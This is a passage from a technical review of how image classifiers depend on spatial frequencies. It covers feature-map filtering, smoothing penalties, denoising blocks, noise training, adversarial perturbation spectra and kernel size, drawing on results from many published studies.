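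Filters in higher layers lowered the network's accuracy on clean images. Raju and Lipasti attribute this to the spectra of the higher maps. In their second-layer maps of an ordinary stop sign, high frequencies are almost as strong as low ones, so a blur removes much of what the next layer receives. They give no accuracy figures for these filters, and the second layer of such a small network is a poor guide to the last stage of a ResNet. Still, one would expect the opposite result if maps became smoother with depth.

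Kashyap tested deeper networks and a stronger filter. The networks perform segmentation, marking the pixels that belong to a polyp in a colonoscopy image or a lesion in a photograph of skin. Their score, Dice, is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

After training, Kashyap took the DFT of the feature maps at many layers, zeroed every coefficient above 0.25 on a normalised frequency scale, and transformed the maps back. If the scale ends at the Nyquist limit, this removes about 95 percent of the coefficients. The table shows the change in Dice for a convolutional network built on a 50-layer ResNet, a state-space network (which processes an image as a sequence) and a transformer.

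| Network | Polyps, image filtered | Polyps, maps filtered | Skin lesions, maps filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50-UNet (convolutional) | −20.0% | −100% | −9.4% |
| VM-UNet (state-space) | −6.2% | −73.2% | −10.3% |
| Swin-UNETR (transformer) | −0.8% | −30.9% | −0.6% |

Filtering the convolutional network's feature maps lowered its score on polyps from 0.960 to 0.000. Before filtering, only 7.1 percent of the energy in its 16 by 16 maps for polyp images was above 60 percent of the Nyquist limit, compared with 10.7 percent in the transformer, which lost far less accuracy. A small share of the energy can therefore matter a great deal, although the filter also removed the middle frequencies. On polyps, the networks with less high-frequency energy were more fragile, but this compares only three networks, and the pattern did not fully hold for skin lesions.

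Kashyap also filtered one stage at a time. The convolutional network's encoder reduces the image to coarse maps in four blocks. Filtering the second block reduced Dice the most for polyps, by 0.537, and filtering the third reduced it the most for skin lesions, by 0.040. The deepest block was not the most sensitive for either dataset, even though a filter with the same nominal cutoff removes the coarsest structure there.

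This may be partly because a U-Net sends maps from several depths directly to the decoder, which builds the full-size mask. The decoder can therefore partly compensate for damage to the deepest maps. An ordinary classifier has no connections that bypass its last stage. Segmentation also requires exact boundaries, whereas classification requires only a label for the object.

The contrast between the two datasets is hard to interpret. The convolutional networks for polyps and skin lesions used differently scaled input images, and the state-space networks used different implementations. Kashyap trained each network with a single random seed, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between test images but not between training runs. The main test also filtered many layers at once, so each filter after the first acted on maps that earlier filters had distorted.

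Fourier augmentation, which alters the spectra of the training images, made the state-space network more robust to filtering of its input images but not of its feature maps. When Kashyap trained the network with this augmentation, the loss from filtering polyp images fell from 6.2 to 1.1 percent, while the loss from filtering the maps remained 73.2 percent.

### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

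Filtering feature maps can make a trained network fail even when the filtered maps still contain the information the task requires. Suppose an 8 by 8 map has a single active cell with a value of 1, and the next layer responds only to values above 0.5. A low-pass filter at a quarter of the Nyquist limit keeps 5 of the 64 coefficients. The peak stays in place but falls to 5/64, or about 0.08, so the next layer no longer responds. A layer trained with the filter could learn a lower threshold and detect the cell again. Two adjacent active cells, however, would merge into one broad bump and be much harder to tell apart.

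The Dice score of zero suggests that something similar happened in the polyp network. If a polyp covers a tenth of the image, a network that marks every pixel as polyp scores 0.18, so lost information alone would not force the score below that. The filter probably also pushed the maps outside the range of values that the later layers had learned to use.

*Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested how much a network can adapt when its convolutions discard high-frequency coefficients of both the input map and the filter, during training as well as testing. An 18-layer ResNet reached 93.69 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the limit, 92.32 percent when its convolutions discarded half of the coefficients, and 85.4 percent when they discarded 85 percent. Even the stricter limit is milder than Kashyap's filter, but it applied to every convolution.

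Accuracy was highest when the frequency limit was the same in training and testing. It fell when the test limit was stricter and also when it was looser, even though the feature maps then kept more high-frequency information. So when filtering a trained network's feature maps lowers its accuracy, at least part of the drop can come from the mismatch between training and testing rather than from the loss of useful detail.

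Networks with stricter limits were also more accurate on images with Gaussian noise. However, the limit also applied to the first convolution, where it removed much of the noise before any ReLU rectified it, so this result does not show that smoothing deep maps helps. The limit did not protect against attackers who could compute gradients through the filter.

### Penalties for rough feature maps

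Another way to obtain smooth maps is to penalise rough ones during training, with no filter in the finished network. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, added a penalty on the total variation of the first layer's maps. For a map $x$, this is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{m,n}\Big(\big|x[m+1,n]-x[m,n]\big| + \big|x[m,n+1]-x[m,n]\big|\Big).$$

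In an 18-layer ResNet trained on 100 ImageNet categories, the penalty reduced the average error on corrupted images from 40.9 to 35.9 percent but raised the error on clean images from 11.8 to 14.8 percent. Errors fell on high-frequency corruptions such as noise but rose on low-frequency ones such as fog. The increase in error on clean images depended on the architecture. In MNasNet, a small network, the error on corrupted images fell from 45.2 to 39.0 percent and the error on clean images hardly changed.

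The benefit was greatest when Saikia and colleagues smoothed the first layer, and it shrank as they moved the penalty deeper. This fits the explanation that rectified noise raises a map's average, which later smoothing cannot undo. But the deeper penalties may have been weaker. The penalty is a sum over all values, and its weight seems to have been the same at every layer, yet the last stage of this ResNet has only a thirty-second as many values as the first layer.

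Smoothing early feature maps does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. *Total Variation Optimization Layers for Computer Vision* (2022) describes layers that directly smooth the maps in the first three blocks of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy was 93.61 percent with these layers and 93.51 percent without them, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The smoothed network handled additive noise better, and a version that sharpened its maps handled blur better.

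Raju and Lipasti also trained their traffic-sign network with a total variation penalty. Even when the attacker adapted the stickers to the penalty, the attack succeeded at most 20 percent of the time for any choice of wrong sign, compared with 90 percent for the original network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91 percent to 85.6 percent. The protection was specific to stickers, and PGD succeeded every time against all the smoothed versions when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

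### Feature denoising blocks

Xie and colleagues designed their denoising blocks to suppress the feature noise that adversarial images cause. Each block works in three steps:

1. Replace the value at every position of the map with an average or median of values from other positions.
2. Mix the channels of the result with a learned 1 by 1 convolution.
3. Add this to the block's original input.

The simplest versions use the mean or median of a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The most effective version uses non-local means, a weighted average over the whole map:

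$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of channel values at position $i$, the function $f$ determines how much position $j$ contributes, and $C(x)$ normalises the result. In the best version, the weights come from a learned comparison of the two positions, as in self-attention. The filter can then average a patch of sky with other sky and not with the bird in front of it, which can reduce noise while keeping edges sharp.

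A block of this kind can be low-pass or high-pass, depending on the weights it learns, even if its filter is a plain mean. For a single channel, the 1 by 1 convolution is a weight $w$, and the block's gain is $1 + w\,m$, where $m$ is the gain of the mean filter. For a 3 by 3 mean, $m$ is 1 at zero frequency and 1/9 for a checkerboard. With $w = 1$, the block multiplies the average by 2 and the checkerboard by 1.11, which makes it low-pass. With $w = -0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and 0.94, which makes it high-pass.

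Xie and colleagues added four non-local blocks to a 152-layer ResNet, one at the end of each stage, and trained the network on ImageNet images that a 30-step PGD attack had altered by up to 16/256 per pixel. They tested it with attacks designed to make the network choose a randomly selected wrong class. Under a 10-step attack, the network was 55.7 percent accurate, while the best earlier defence had reached 27.9 percent. The same ResNet without the blocks reached 52.5 percent after the same training, so the blocks account for only 3.2 points of the 27.8-point improvement over the earlier defence. Under a 2,000-step attack, the blocks raised accuracy from 39.2 to 42.6 percent.

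Control experiments with attacks designed on other networks weaken the case for local smoothing. The ResNet alone was 43.1 percent accurate, and adding blocks with the 1 by 1 convolution but no averaging raised this to 44.1 percent. Blocks with local filters scored between 43.6 and 44.4 percent, no clear improvement on the unfiltered blocks, while non-local blocks reached 46.4 percent. Local filters did outperform the unfiltered blocks when the attacker had full access to the network.

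Denoising alone was also not enough. Without the 1 by 1 convolution, accuracy under a 100-step attack fell from 45.5 to 36.8 percent, and without the connection that adds the original input, training failed. In the 152-layer ResNet trained only on clean images, none of the blocks changed clean accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, although non-local blocks raised it by 0.7 points in a 50-layer ResNet.

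Later tests with stronger attacks found little or no benefit from denoising blocks. An untargeted attack counts any wrong answer as a success, which makes it harder to resist than an attack that aims for one random class. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran an untargeted attack on the published networks with the same limit of 16 brightness levels. The network with denoising blocks was 7.5 percent accurate and the one without them 6.3 percent, a difference of 12 images out of 1,000. In networks they trained for a smaller limit of 4 brightness levels, the blocks slightly lowered accuracy, from 39.7 to 38.9 percent.

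Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, attacked the same published networks by aiming separately for each of the most likely wrong classes. The blocks had appeared to help under ordinary PGD, but the two networks performed equally well under this attack. They note that this need not contradict the original results, which concern random target classes. The blocks may make it harder to push an image into one particular class but no harder to push it out of the correct one.

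### A learned balance of low and high frequencies

The module in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* controls frequencies more directly. It sits at the ends of a network's stages, where the paper had found the most high-frequency content. A Gaussian low-pass filter splits each map $x$ into a smooth part $\hat{x}$ and a remainder, and the output is

$$\alpha\,\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x}).$$

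The network learns the weight $\alpha$, between 0.5 and 1, for each channel. During training, the filter's cutoff falls steadily to a quarter of its starting value. The learned weights averaged 0.69 in the first stage of a WideResNet and 0.77 in the third. At these averages, the module reduces the highest frequencies, relative to the lowest, to about 45 percent in the first stage and 30 percent in the third.

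All the networks in the comparison used adversarial training, so the differences in the table show the module's added effect. TRADES is a variant of this training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that has exposed weaknesses in many defences that appeared strong. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), for example, it reduced the accuracy of one published defence from a reported 52.8 percent to 26.3 percent.

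| Network and training | AutoAttack, without module | AutoAttack, with module | Change in clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, standard | 47.42% | 49.26% | −2.2 points |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.55% | 49.93% | −2.3 points |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 50.21% | 51.28% | +0.2 points |
| WideResNet, standard | 51.43% | 51.87% | +0.7 points |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 52.30% | 52.88% | −0.1 points |
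| WideResNet, AWP | 53.90% | 55.18% | −0.4 points |

The module improved average accuracy over five runs under attack in every CIFAR-10 case, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 22.37 to 25.19 percent.

Filtering probably does not explain all of this improvement. In one experiment, the researchers fixed α for every channel instead of letting the network learn it. With α = 0.5, the formula reduces to $x/2$, so the module halves every value and filters nothing. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was still 53.91 percent, compared with 54.75 percent for learned α. The experiment appears to use TRADES, since the score for learned α matches the main TRADES result. If so, about 1.4 points of the 2.2-point improvement came without any filtering, because TRADES without the module scored 52.53 percent.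 With α = 0.1, which strongly favours high frequencies, accuracy was 53.19 percent.

The paper also compares the module with a defence that filters the input images. On a WideResNet, the module with AWP reached 85.15 percent accuracy on clean images and 55.18 percent under AutoAttack, while the best version of that defence reached 81.09 and 54.35 percent. The paper attributes the defence's lower clean accuracy to detail lost from the images. But AWP without the module reached 85.57 percent on clean images, so the comparison does not show that filtering the maps preserves accuracy better than filtering the image.

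### Testing reliance in a classifier

Kashyap's results show that later layers can rely heavily on fine variation in the maps they receive, but the band-limited networks show that a classifier can learn to do without much of it. Filtering one stage of an ordinary classifier and retraining only the layers after it would test how much of this variation the classifier needs. If accuracy recovered, the original drop would have come mainly from the mismatch between the filtered maps and those the later layers were trained on. Repeating the test with the same amount of energy removed from low frequencies instead, leaving the average unchanged, would show whether high frequencies matter more.

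Applying an ideal low-pass filter to the last feature maps of a 50-layer ResNet, just before global average pooling, leaves every class score unchanged because the pooling keeps only each map's zero-frequency component. This test therefore cannot show whether the maps are smooth or checkerboards, or whether noise in the image has already shifted their averages enough to change the predicted class.

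## How training changes robustness to high-frequency noise

The training method strongly affects whether noise in an image changes the class a network predicts. Yin and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 in several ways, and accuracy on the same noisy images differed by more than 20 percentage points. The training that helped most against noise also made the network much less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images.

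### Training on noisy images

All the networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. One used no other augmentation, and another added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the brightness range. A third used adversarial training, and a fourth used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. The test set, CIFAR-10-C, is the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Shot noise, one of its 15 corruptions, imitates the graininess of photographs taken in low light.

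| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Yin and colleagues explain these results in terms of frequency. Their heat maps of test error show that, compared with ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. On added noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the network trained by either method. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also describes weakness against low-frequency perturbations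 as a disadvantage of both methods.

The trade-off also appeared in a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Training with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on images with that noise from 45 to 70 percent, but lowered it from 57 to 47 percent on foggy images and from 44 to 36 percent on low-contrast images.

A linear model shows why noise training should favour low frequencies. Suppose the model predicts a label from an image's Fourier coefficients, as in the analysis by Godfrey and colleagues, and the training images contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at every frequency. Apart from a constant, the expected squared error at frequency $k$ is

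$$\tau_k\,|v_k - v_k^{\text{LS}}|^2 + \sigma^2\,|v_k|^2.$$

This is the earlier expression for weight decay, with the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in place of the penalty λ. Training with noise therefore shrinks the weights most at frequencies where the images vary less than the noise, which in photographs are the high frequencies.

The frequency explanation fits noise better than contrast. Lowering an image's contrast multiplies every frequency except the average by the same factor, so a network cannot avoid the effect by relying on finer detail. Yin and colleagues classify lower contrast as a low-frequency corruption because the difference between the original and altered images has the same spectrum as a photograph.

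Noise training may also hurt accuracy on low-contrast images by making the network suppress weak signals. Suppose a channel responds to an edge with a value of 1 and to noise with random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting 0.6 before the ReLU cuts the average of the rectified noise from 0.12 to 0.003 and still leaves 0.4 for the edge. But if the contrast falls to a quarter, the edge's response is only 0.25 before the subtraction, and the ReLU removes it.

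AutoAugment largely avoided the trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from its transformations, and it still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73 to 71 percent. It helped less against shot noise than training with Gaussian noise did. They also caution that the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

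### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

Frequency alone does not explain these results, because training on low-frequency noise did not help with fog. Yin and colleagues trained on "fog noise", random noise in which each frequency has the same typical strength as in the fog corruption. Accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity, from 96 to 91 percent in the lightest fog and from 74 to 46 percent in the densest.

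The network did become more robust to single low-frequency waves. Robustness to individual waves in a heat map therefore does not guarantee robustness to a corruption made mostly of those waves. Fog noise matches fog in the strength of each frequency but not in how the waves line up to form clouds. Real fog also reduces the contrast of whatever is behind it.

Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore because they hold most of the information in a natural image. A network can discard fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but discarding coarse structure to resist fog leaves it much less information for classifying the image.

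### Fine detail that people barely see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how much a network can depend on fine detail. They split CIFAR-10 images at 12 cycles per image and gave the two parts separately to an 18-layer ResNet. In eight examples, the network classified the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such images are.

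Wang and colleagues derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from images that a network classifies correctly only when their fine detail is present. Removing that detail is itself a perturbation that causes an error, so the network cannot be robust on those images to all perturbations of that size. The argument is valid, but it applies only to images of this kind.

Networks trained on only the low frequencies of each image reached 62 to 77 percent accuracy on complete images, depending on the cutoff. Those trained on only the high frequencies reached 9 to 20 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The complete test images also contained strong low frequencies that were absent from the second group's training images, so that group's low accuracy does not show that high frequencies contain little useful information.

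Networks classify filtered images much better when they were trained on images with the same filter. Yin and colleagues reached 50 percent accuracy on ImageNet using only high frequencies that people can barely see. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on each of eight frequency bands of ImageNet images. Accuracy was 58.6 percent with frequencies from 0 to 15 cycles per image, 58.7 percent from 60 to 75, and 52.8 percent from 105 to 120, compared with 73.2 percent for complete images. Every band therefore contains enough information to classify many images, and much of that information is redundant across bands.

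The frequencies an ordinary network relies on vary with the dataset. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided the spectrum into bands with equal shares of the images' energy and removed one band at a time from the test images. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, removing middle or high bands reduced accuracy the most. On larger photographs of animals and faces, lower bands mattered more. Architecture (VGG, ResNet or DenseNet) and depth made little difference to this pattern.

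In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training made the network less responsive to the finest detail. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, made the network use high frequencies more, with little change in accuracy.

### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Many defences against adversarial attacks remove high frequencies from the image, on the theory that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency. Yin and colleagues tested this by taking the DFT of successful PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. The perturbations for the ordinary network had roughly equal strength at every frequency, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with natural images. Those for the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, much like natural images.

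The attack method adds some high frequencies. In its usual form, PGD moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step, based only on the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is a sine wave, the step is a square wave, which has about 19 percent of its power at higher harmonics. The spectrum of a perturbation can therefore make a network look more sensitive to fine detail than it is.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected an 18-layer ResNet's output, and found that the result for CIFAR-10 does not hold for other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the most influential frequencies were high before adversarial training and lower after it. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, they were already in the low-to-middle range before adversarial training, which concentrated them further.

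The datasets also differed in how much networks needed low frequencies to learn. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90 percent of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the spectrum during training, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

Resolution could explain part of the difference. The highest frequency in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image is 16 cycles per image, which would count as low in a 224-pixel photograph. However, Maiya and colleagues saw similar patterns when they varied the image size, so resolution is probably not the whole explanation.

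Later studies support the dependence on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the spectrum of a perturbation depends on both the dataset and the network's frequency preference. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reported that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than the corresponding CIFAR-10 model.

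Removing high frequencies does not make a network safe, even where perturbations contain many of them, because an attacker can use other frequencies. Zhang, Luo and colleagues limited attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network to one frequency band at a time. Accuracy fell from 73.2 percent to 3.9 percent when the attack used frequencies from 90 to 105 cycles per image, and to 17.5 percent when it used those from 0 to 15. The low-band attack was less effective, but that band contains only about a thirteenth as many coefficients for the attacker to choose from.

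Maiya and colleagues trained networks on perturbations limited to particular frequencies and found that the networks resisted attacks at those frequencies, including low ones. They present this as evidence against the fog noise result, but the two results are compatible. Yin and colleagues had also found that training on low-frequency noise improved robustness to low-frequency waves, although accuracy on fog got worse.

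### Weight decay

*Frequency Regularization* found that weight decay made a real ResNet less robust to noise. This is the opposite of what happens in the linear model, where weight decay has the same effect as noise training and so should make a network more robust. The study trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with strong weight decay, with dropout (which randomly switches off values during training) or with neither. It used the DFT of the filters to measure how much their high-frequency energy grew during training.

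| Training | Final high-frequency energy, relative to the start | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 5.5 times | 92.0% |
| Weight decay | 2.4 times | 94.5% |
| Dropout | 2.6 times | 91.7% |

The network with weight decay was over 6 percent more accurate than the unregularised one on blurred images, but its accuracy fell faster as Gaussian noise increased. The study suggests that the network became too specialised in smooth images and failed when noise disturbed their low frequencies. This explanation is hard to reconcile with noise training, which also shifts a network towards low frequencies but makes it much more robust to Gaussian noise.

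The energy measurements are also only weak evidence that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter. They measure the absolute energy of the high frequencies, which falls when all the weights shrink. Making every weight a third smaller would account for the whole difference between 5.5 and 2.4 without changing the filters' relative response to different frequencies. In a ResNet, it would not change the output either, because the normalisation after each convolution rescales every channel.

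The study also trained a small network to reproduce a sum of three sine waves, and moderate weight decay weakened the two faster waves much more than the slowest. But that experiment concerns response frequency, not spatial frequency in an image. The study's noise result fits better with Petrini and colleagues' finding that more accurate networks tend to be more sensitive to noise.

### Low-frequency shortcuts

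A preference for low frequencies can make a network less accurate even on clean images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying fabrics, terrain and microscope images of tissue. The 50-layer ResNets in the study based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which mainly reflect shading and camera effects.

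When Şirin and colleagues removed these frequencies from both the training and test images, accuracy improved by up to 10 percent. The networks had therefore learned to rely on simple cues as a shortcut when finer detail would have been more useful. On CIFAR-10, where the networks used a wider range of frequencies, accuracy improved by only 0.6 percent.

Because of the shortcut, blur hardly reduced the networks' accuracy, since it leaves low frequencies intact, but fog reduced it by up to 70 percent. Removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40 percent. Part of this gain probably came from removing the fog itself, because the researchers filtered the test images after adding it.

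A test on ordinary photographs avoids this problem. The networks learned to recognise objects against some kinds of background, such as grass and rock, and then had to recognise them against others. Removing the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by 8 percent in one case and 4 percent in another.

### Natural jammers

High frequencies can also mislead a network in unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 50-layer ResNet with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network was more accurate overall (76.2 versus 70.4 percent), but the adversarially trained one correctly classified 2,140 images that the ordinary one got wrong. The paper calls the misleading patterns in these images natural jammers.

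Filtering out frequencies above 50 cycles per image corrected the ordinary network's classification of 31.8 percent of the 2,140 images (about 680). Fine detail had apparently contributed to its earlier errors on those images. But the same filter caused errors on 14.9 percent of the 33,071 images that both networks had classified correctly (about 4,900).

The 31.8 percent figure also partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the images. The ordinary network was wrong on all of them, so a change in its predictions could only help. Cropping 2 percent of the image's edge had a similar effect without targeting high frequencies. It removed 738 images from the group of 2,140 and added 873 others. Many of these images are probably borderline cases, where any small change can make the prediction right or wrong.

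Zhang and colleagues then transferred the high frequencies of misclassified images to images that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network repeated the original wrong prediction for only 0.17 percent of these combinations. The researchers conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of the image. The data fit this conclusion, but the test is strict because the transferred detail has to produce one particular wrong class out of 1,000 in an image that may be easy to recognise.

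### Does a low-frequency preference cause robustness?

Noise training makes networks rely more on low frequencies and become more robust to noise, but the first effect need not cause the second. A direct test is to impose a preference for low frequencies in another way, as Yin and colleagues did by placing a low-pass filter in front of a 50-layer ResNet during both training and testing on ImageNet. The filter kept about 4 percent of the coefficients, so it removed about 96 percent of the power of white noise.

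| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76% | 45% |
| Low-pass filter | 71% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise | 74% | 70% |

This extreme filter recovered only 4 of the 25 points that noise training gained. On CIFAR-10, a milder filter raised accuracy on shot noise from 68 to 74 percent, compared with 92 percent for noise training. Most of the benefit of noise training must therefore come from something other than ignoring high frequencies, such as learning to classify despite noise in the frequencies the network still uses.

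Clipping may explain some of the errors that remain after low-pass filtering. Pixel values cannot go below black or above white, so noise on average brightens dark areas and darkens bright ones. This changes the image's low frequencies, so a low-pass filter cannot undo it.

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the network's preference without filtering its input. They computed the spectrum of the gradient, as Krishnamachari and colleagues did, and rewarded the network during training for having more low frequencies in it. For one row of the spectrum with magnitudes $M_1$ to $M_l$, from lowest to highest frequency, the reward is based on

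$$\log \mathcal{B} = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \alpha_i \log M_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ falls in equal steps from 1 to −1. The weights add up to zero, so the network cannot increase this quantity by simply making the whole gradient larger or smaller.

On CIFAR-10, this reduced an 18-layer ResNet's average error on corrupted images by about 4 percent relative to ordinary training, without changing clean accuracy. The network improved on 14 of 19 corruptions. This is good evidence that a low-frequency preference can improve robustness, but the effect is small. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), training the same kind of network to have more low-frequency activations raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 68.3 to 68.6 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

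Training only on low frequencies can make a network easier to attack. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues limited an attack to frequencies from 0 to 15 cycles per image, a network trained on only those frequencies was 0.3 percent accurate, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. The ordinary network could still use finer detail, which the attack mostly did not change.

Training on low-frequency images does not always make a model rely more on low frequencies. *FastDINOv2* (2025) reports that a vision transformer became more robust to low-frequency corruptions when its training started with low-frequency images, and interprets this as a stronger reliance on high frequencies.

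In the most detailed test of cause and effect, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*) studied 18-layer ResNets trained to classify images and to match human brain activity in one of seven visual areas. Networks trained to match later visual areas were more robust to adversarial attacks.

The researchers estimated each network's frequency reliance from the spectrum of successful attacks on it. They used a rank correlation to compare these estimates with robustness across the guided networks and several controls. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

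| Frequencies, cycles per image | Correlation between reliance and robustness |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

People depend most on the band from 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects. From these correlations alone, one would expect a network that relies more on this band, or on the lowest frequencies, to be more robust.

Shao and colleagues tested this by training new networks without brain data. In 30 or 50 percent of the training images, they randomly shifted the waves outside a chosen band, which destroys the patterns those waves form but keeps their strength. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band. But despite the correlation of 0.98, those that relied more on the 28-to-56-cycle band became less robust, as did networks that learned to favour both this band and the lowest frequencies.

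Favouring low frequencies alone improved robustness modestly at most, even though it shifted the networks' reliance towards low frequencies much further than brain guidance had. If this shift were the main cause of robustness, these networks should have been at least as robust as the guided ones. Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency preference is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like features. Their experiments measured only adversarial robustness, but Yin and colleagues' filter results suggest a similar conclusion for random noise.

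A comparison of many training methods also gives little support to frequency preference as a general explanation of robustness. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) examined 48 networks with the same 50-layer ResNet architecture but different training. It measured how much accuracy each network kept on low-pass and high-pass images and compared this with accuracy on corrupted images, drawings, adversarial images and ordinary test sets. No frequency preference predicted performance across all of these tests, and some correlations were reversed in adversarially trained networks. Studies of only adversarially trained networks can therefore find a relationship between frequency and robustness that does not hold for other kinds of training.

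## Kernel size, skip connections, final pooling and attention

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 networks with the same architecture but different training. The effect of architecture is usually harder to isolate, because networks of different designs also tend to differ in size, training images and augmentation. The most informative experiments change one part of a network and retrain it under the same conditions, but few of them measure robustness to noise.

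### Kernel size

A small filter cannot treat two nearby frequencies very differently. In one dimension, a symmetric filter with weights [b, a, b] has the gain

$$a + 2b\cos(2\pi f),$$

which changes gradually between zero frequency and the Nyquist limit. Suppose the filter has to pass a wave at 1/8 cycle per sample unchanged and block one at 1/4. The only solution is [0.71, 0, 0.71], which amplifies the finest possible wave by 1.41 and leaves the power of white noise unchanged. With five weights, [0.21, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.21] meets both conditions, also blocks the finest wave, and leaves only 60 percent of the noise power.

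In *As large as it gets*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) investigated how large filters become in training when their size is not limited. Their layers take the DFT of each feature map, multiply every frequency by a learned gain and transform the result back. A small network computes the gains from the frequency coordinates, so the number of weights does not grow with the size of the filter, which can be as large as the map. Layers with a stride of 2 kept their ordinary filters.

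On ImageNet, most learned filters were not much larger than 9 by 9. In the first stage of a 50-layer ResNet, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 patterns explained most of the variation among the filters. In later stages, a single central weight explained most of it. These later filters apparently did little smoothing or sharpening, like 1 by 1 filters.

There were exceptions, such as MobileNet-v2, where about 15 percent of the filters at the highest resolution covered at least 56 by 56 values. On CIFAR-10, the filters in ResNets barely exceeded 5 by 5. The measurements better support 9 by 9 as an upper limit for most filters than as the predominant size, which is how Grabinski (2025) describes it in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*.

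The new layers filter each channel separately and then mix the channels with a 1 by 1 convolution. A 50-layer ResNet with this arrangement reached 79.65 percent accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 79.13 percent for the ordinary ResNet. The same arrangement with 3 by 3 filters reached 77.76 percent, so allowing the layers to learn larger filters added about two percentage points.

Theory doesn't clearly predict how filter size affects robustness to noise. Larger filters can isolate useful frequencies better, but they also sum over more values, and Tomasini and colleagues showed that rectified noise accumulates as the receptive field grows.

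The most direct test is in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They studied RepLKNet, a convolutional network with filters of up to 31 by 31, and trained a version with 3 by 3 filters in place of all the large ones. Noise at 0.7 of the Nyquist limit reduced the original's accuracy by 5.0 points and the small-filter version's by 10.6. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, the original was 49.2 percent accurate and the small-filter version 39.1 percent.

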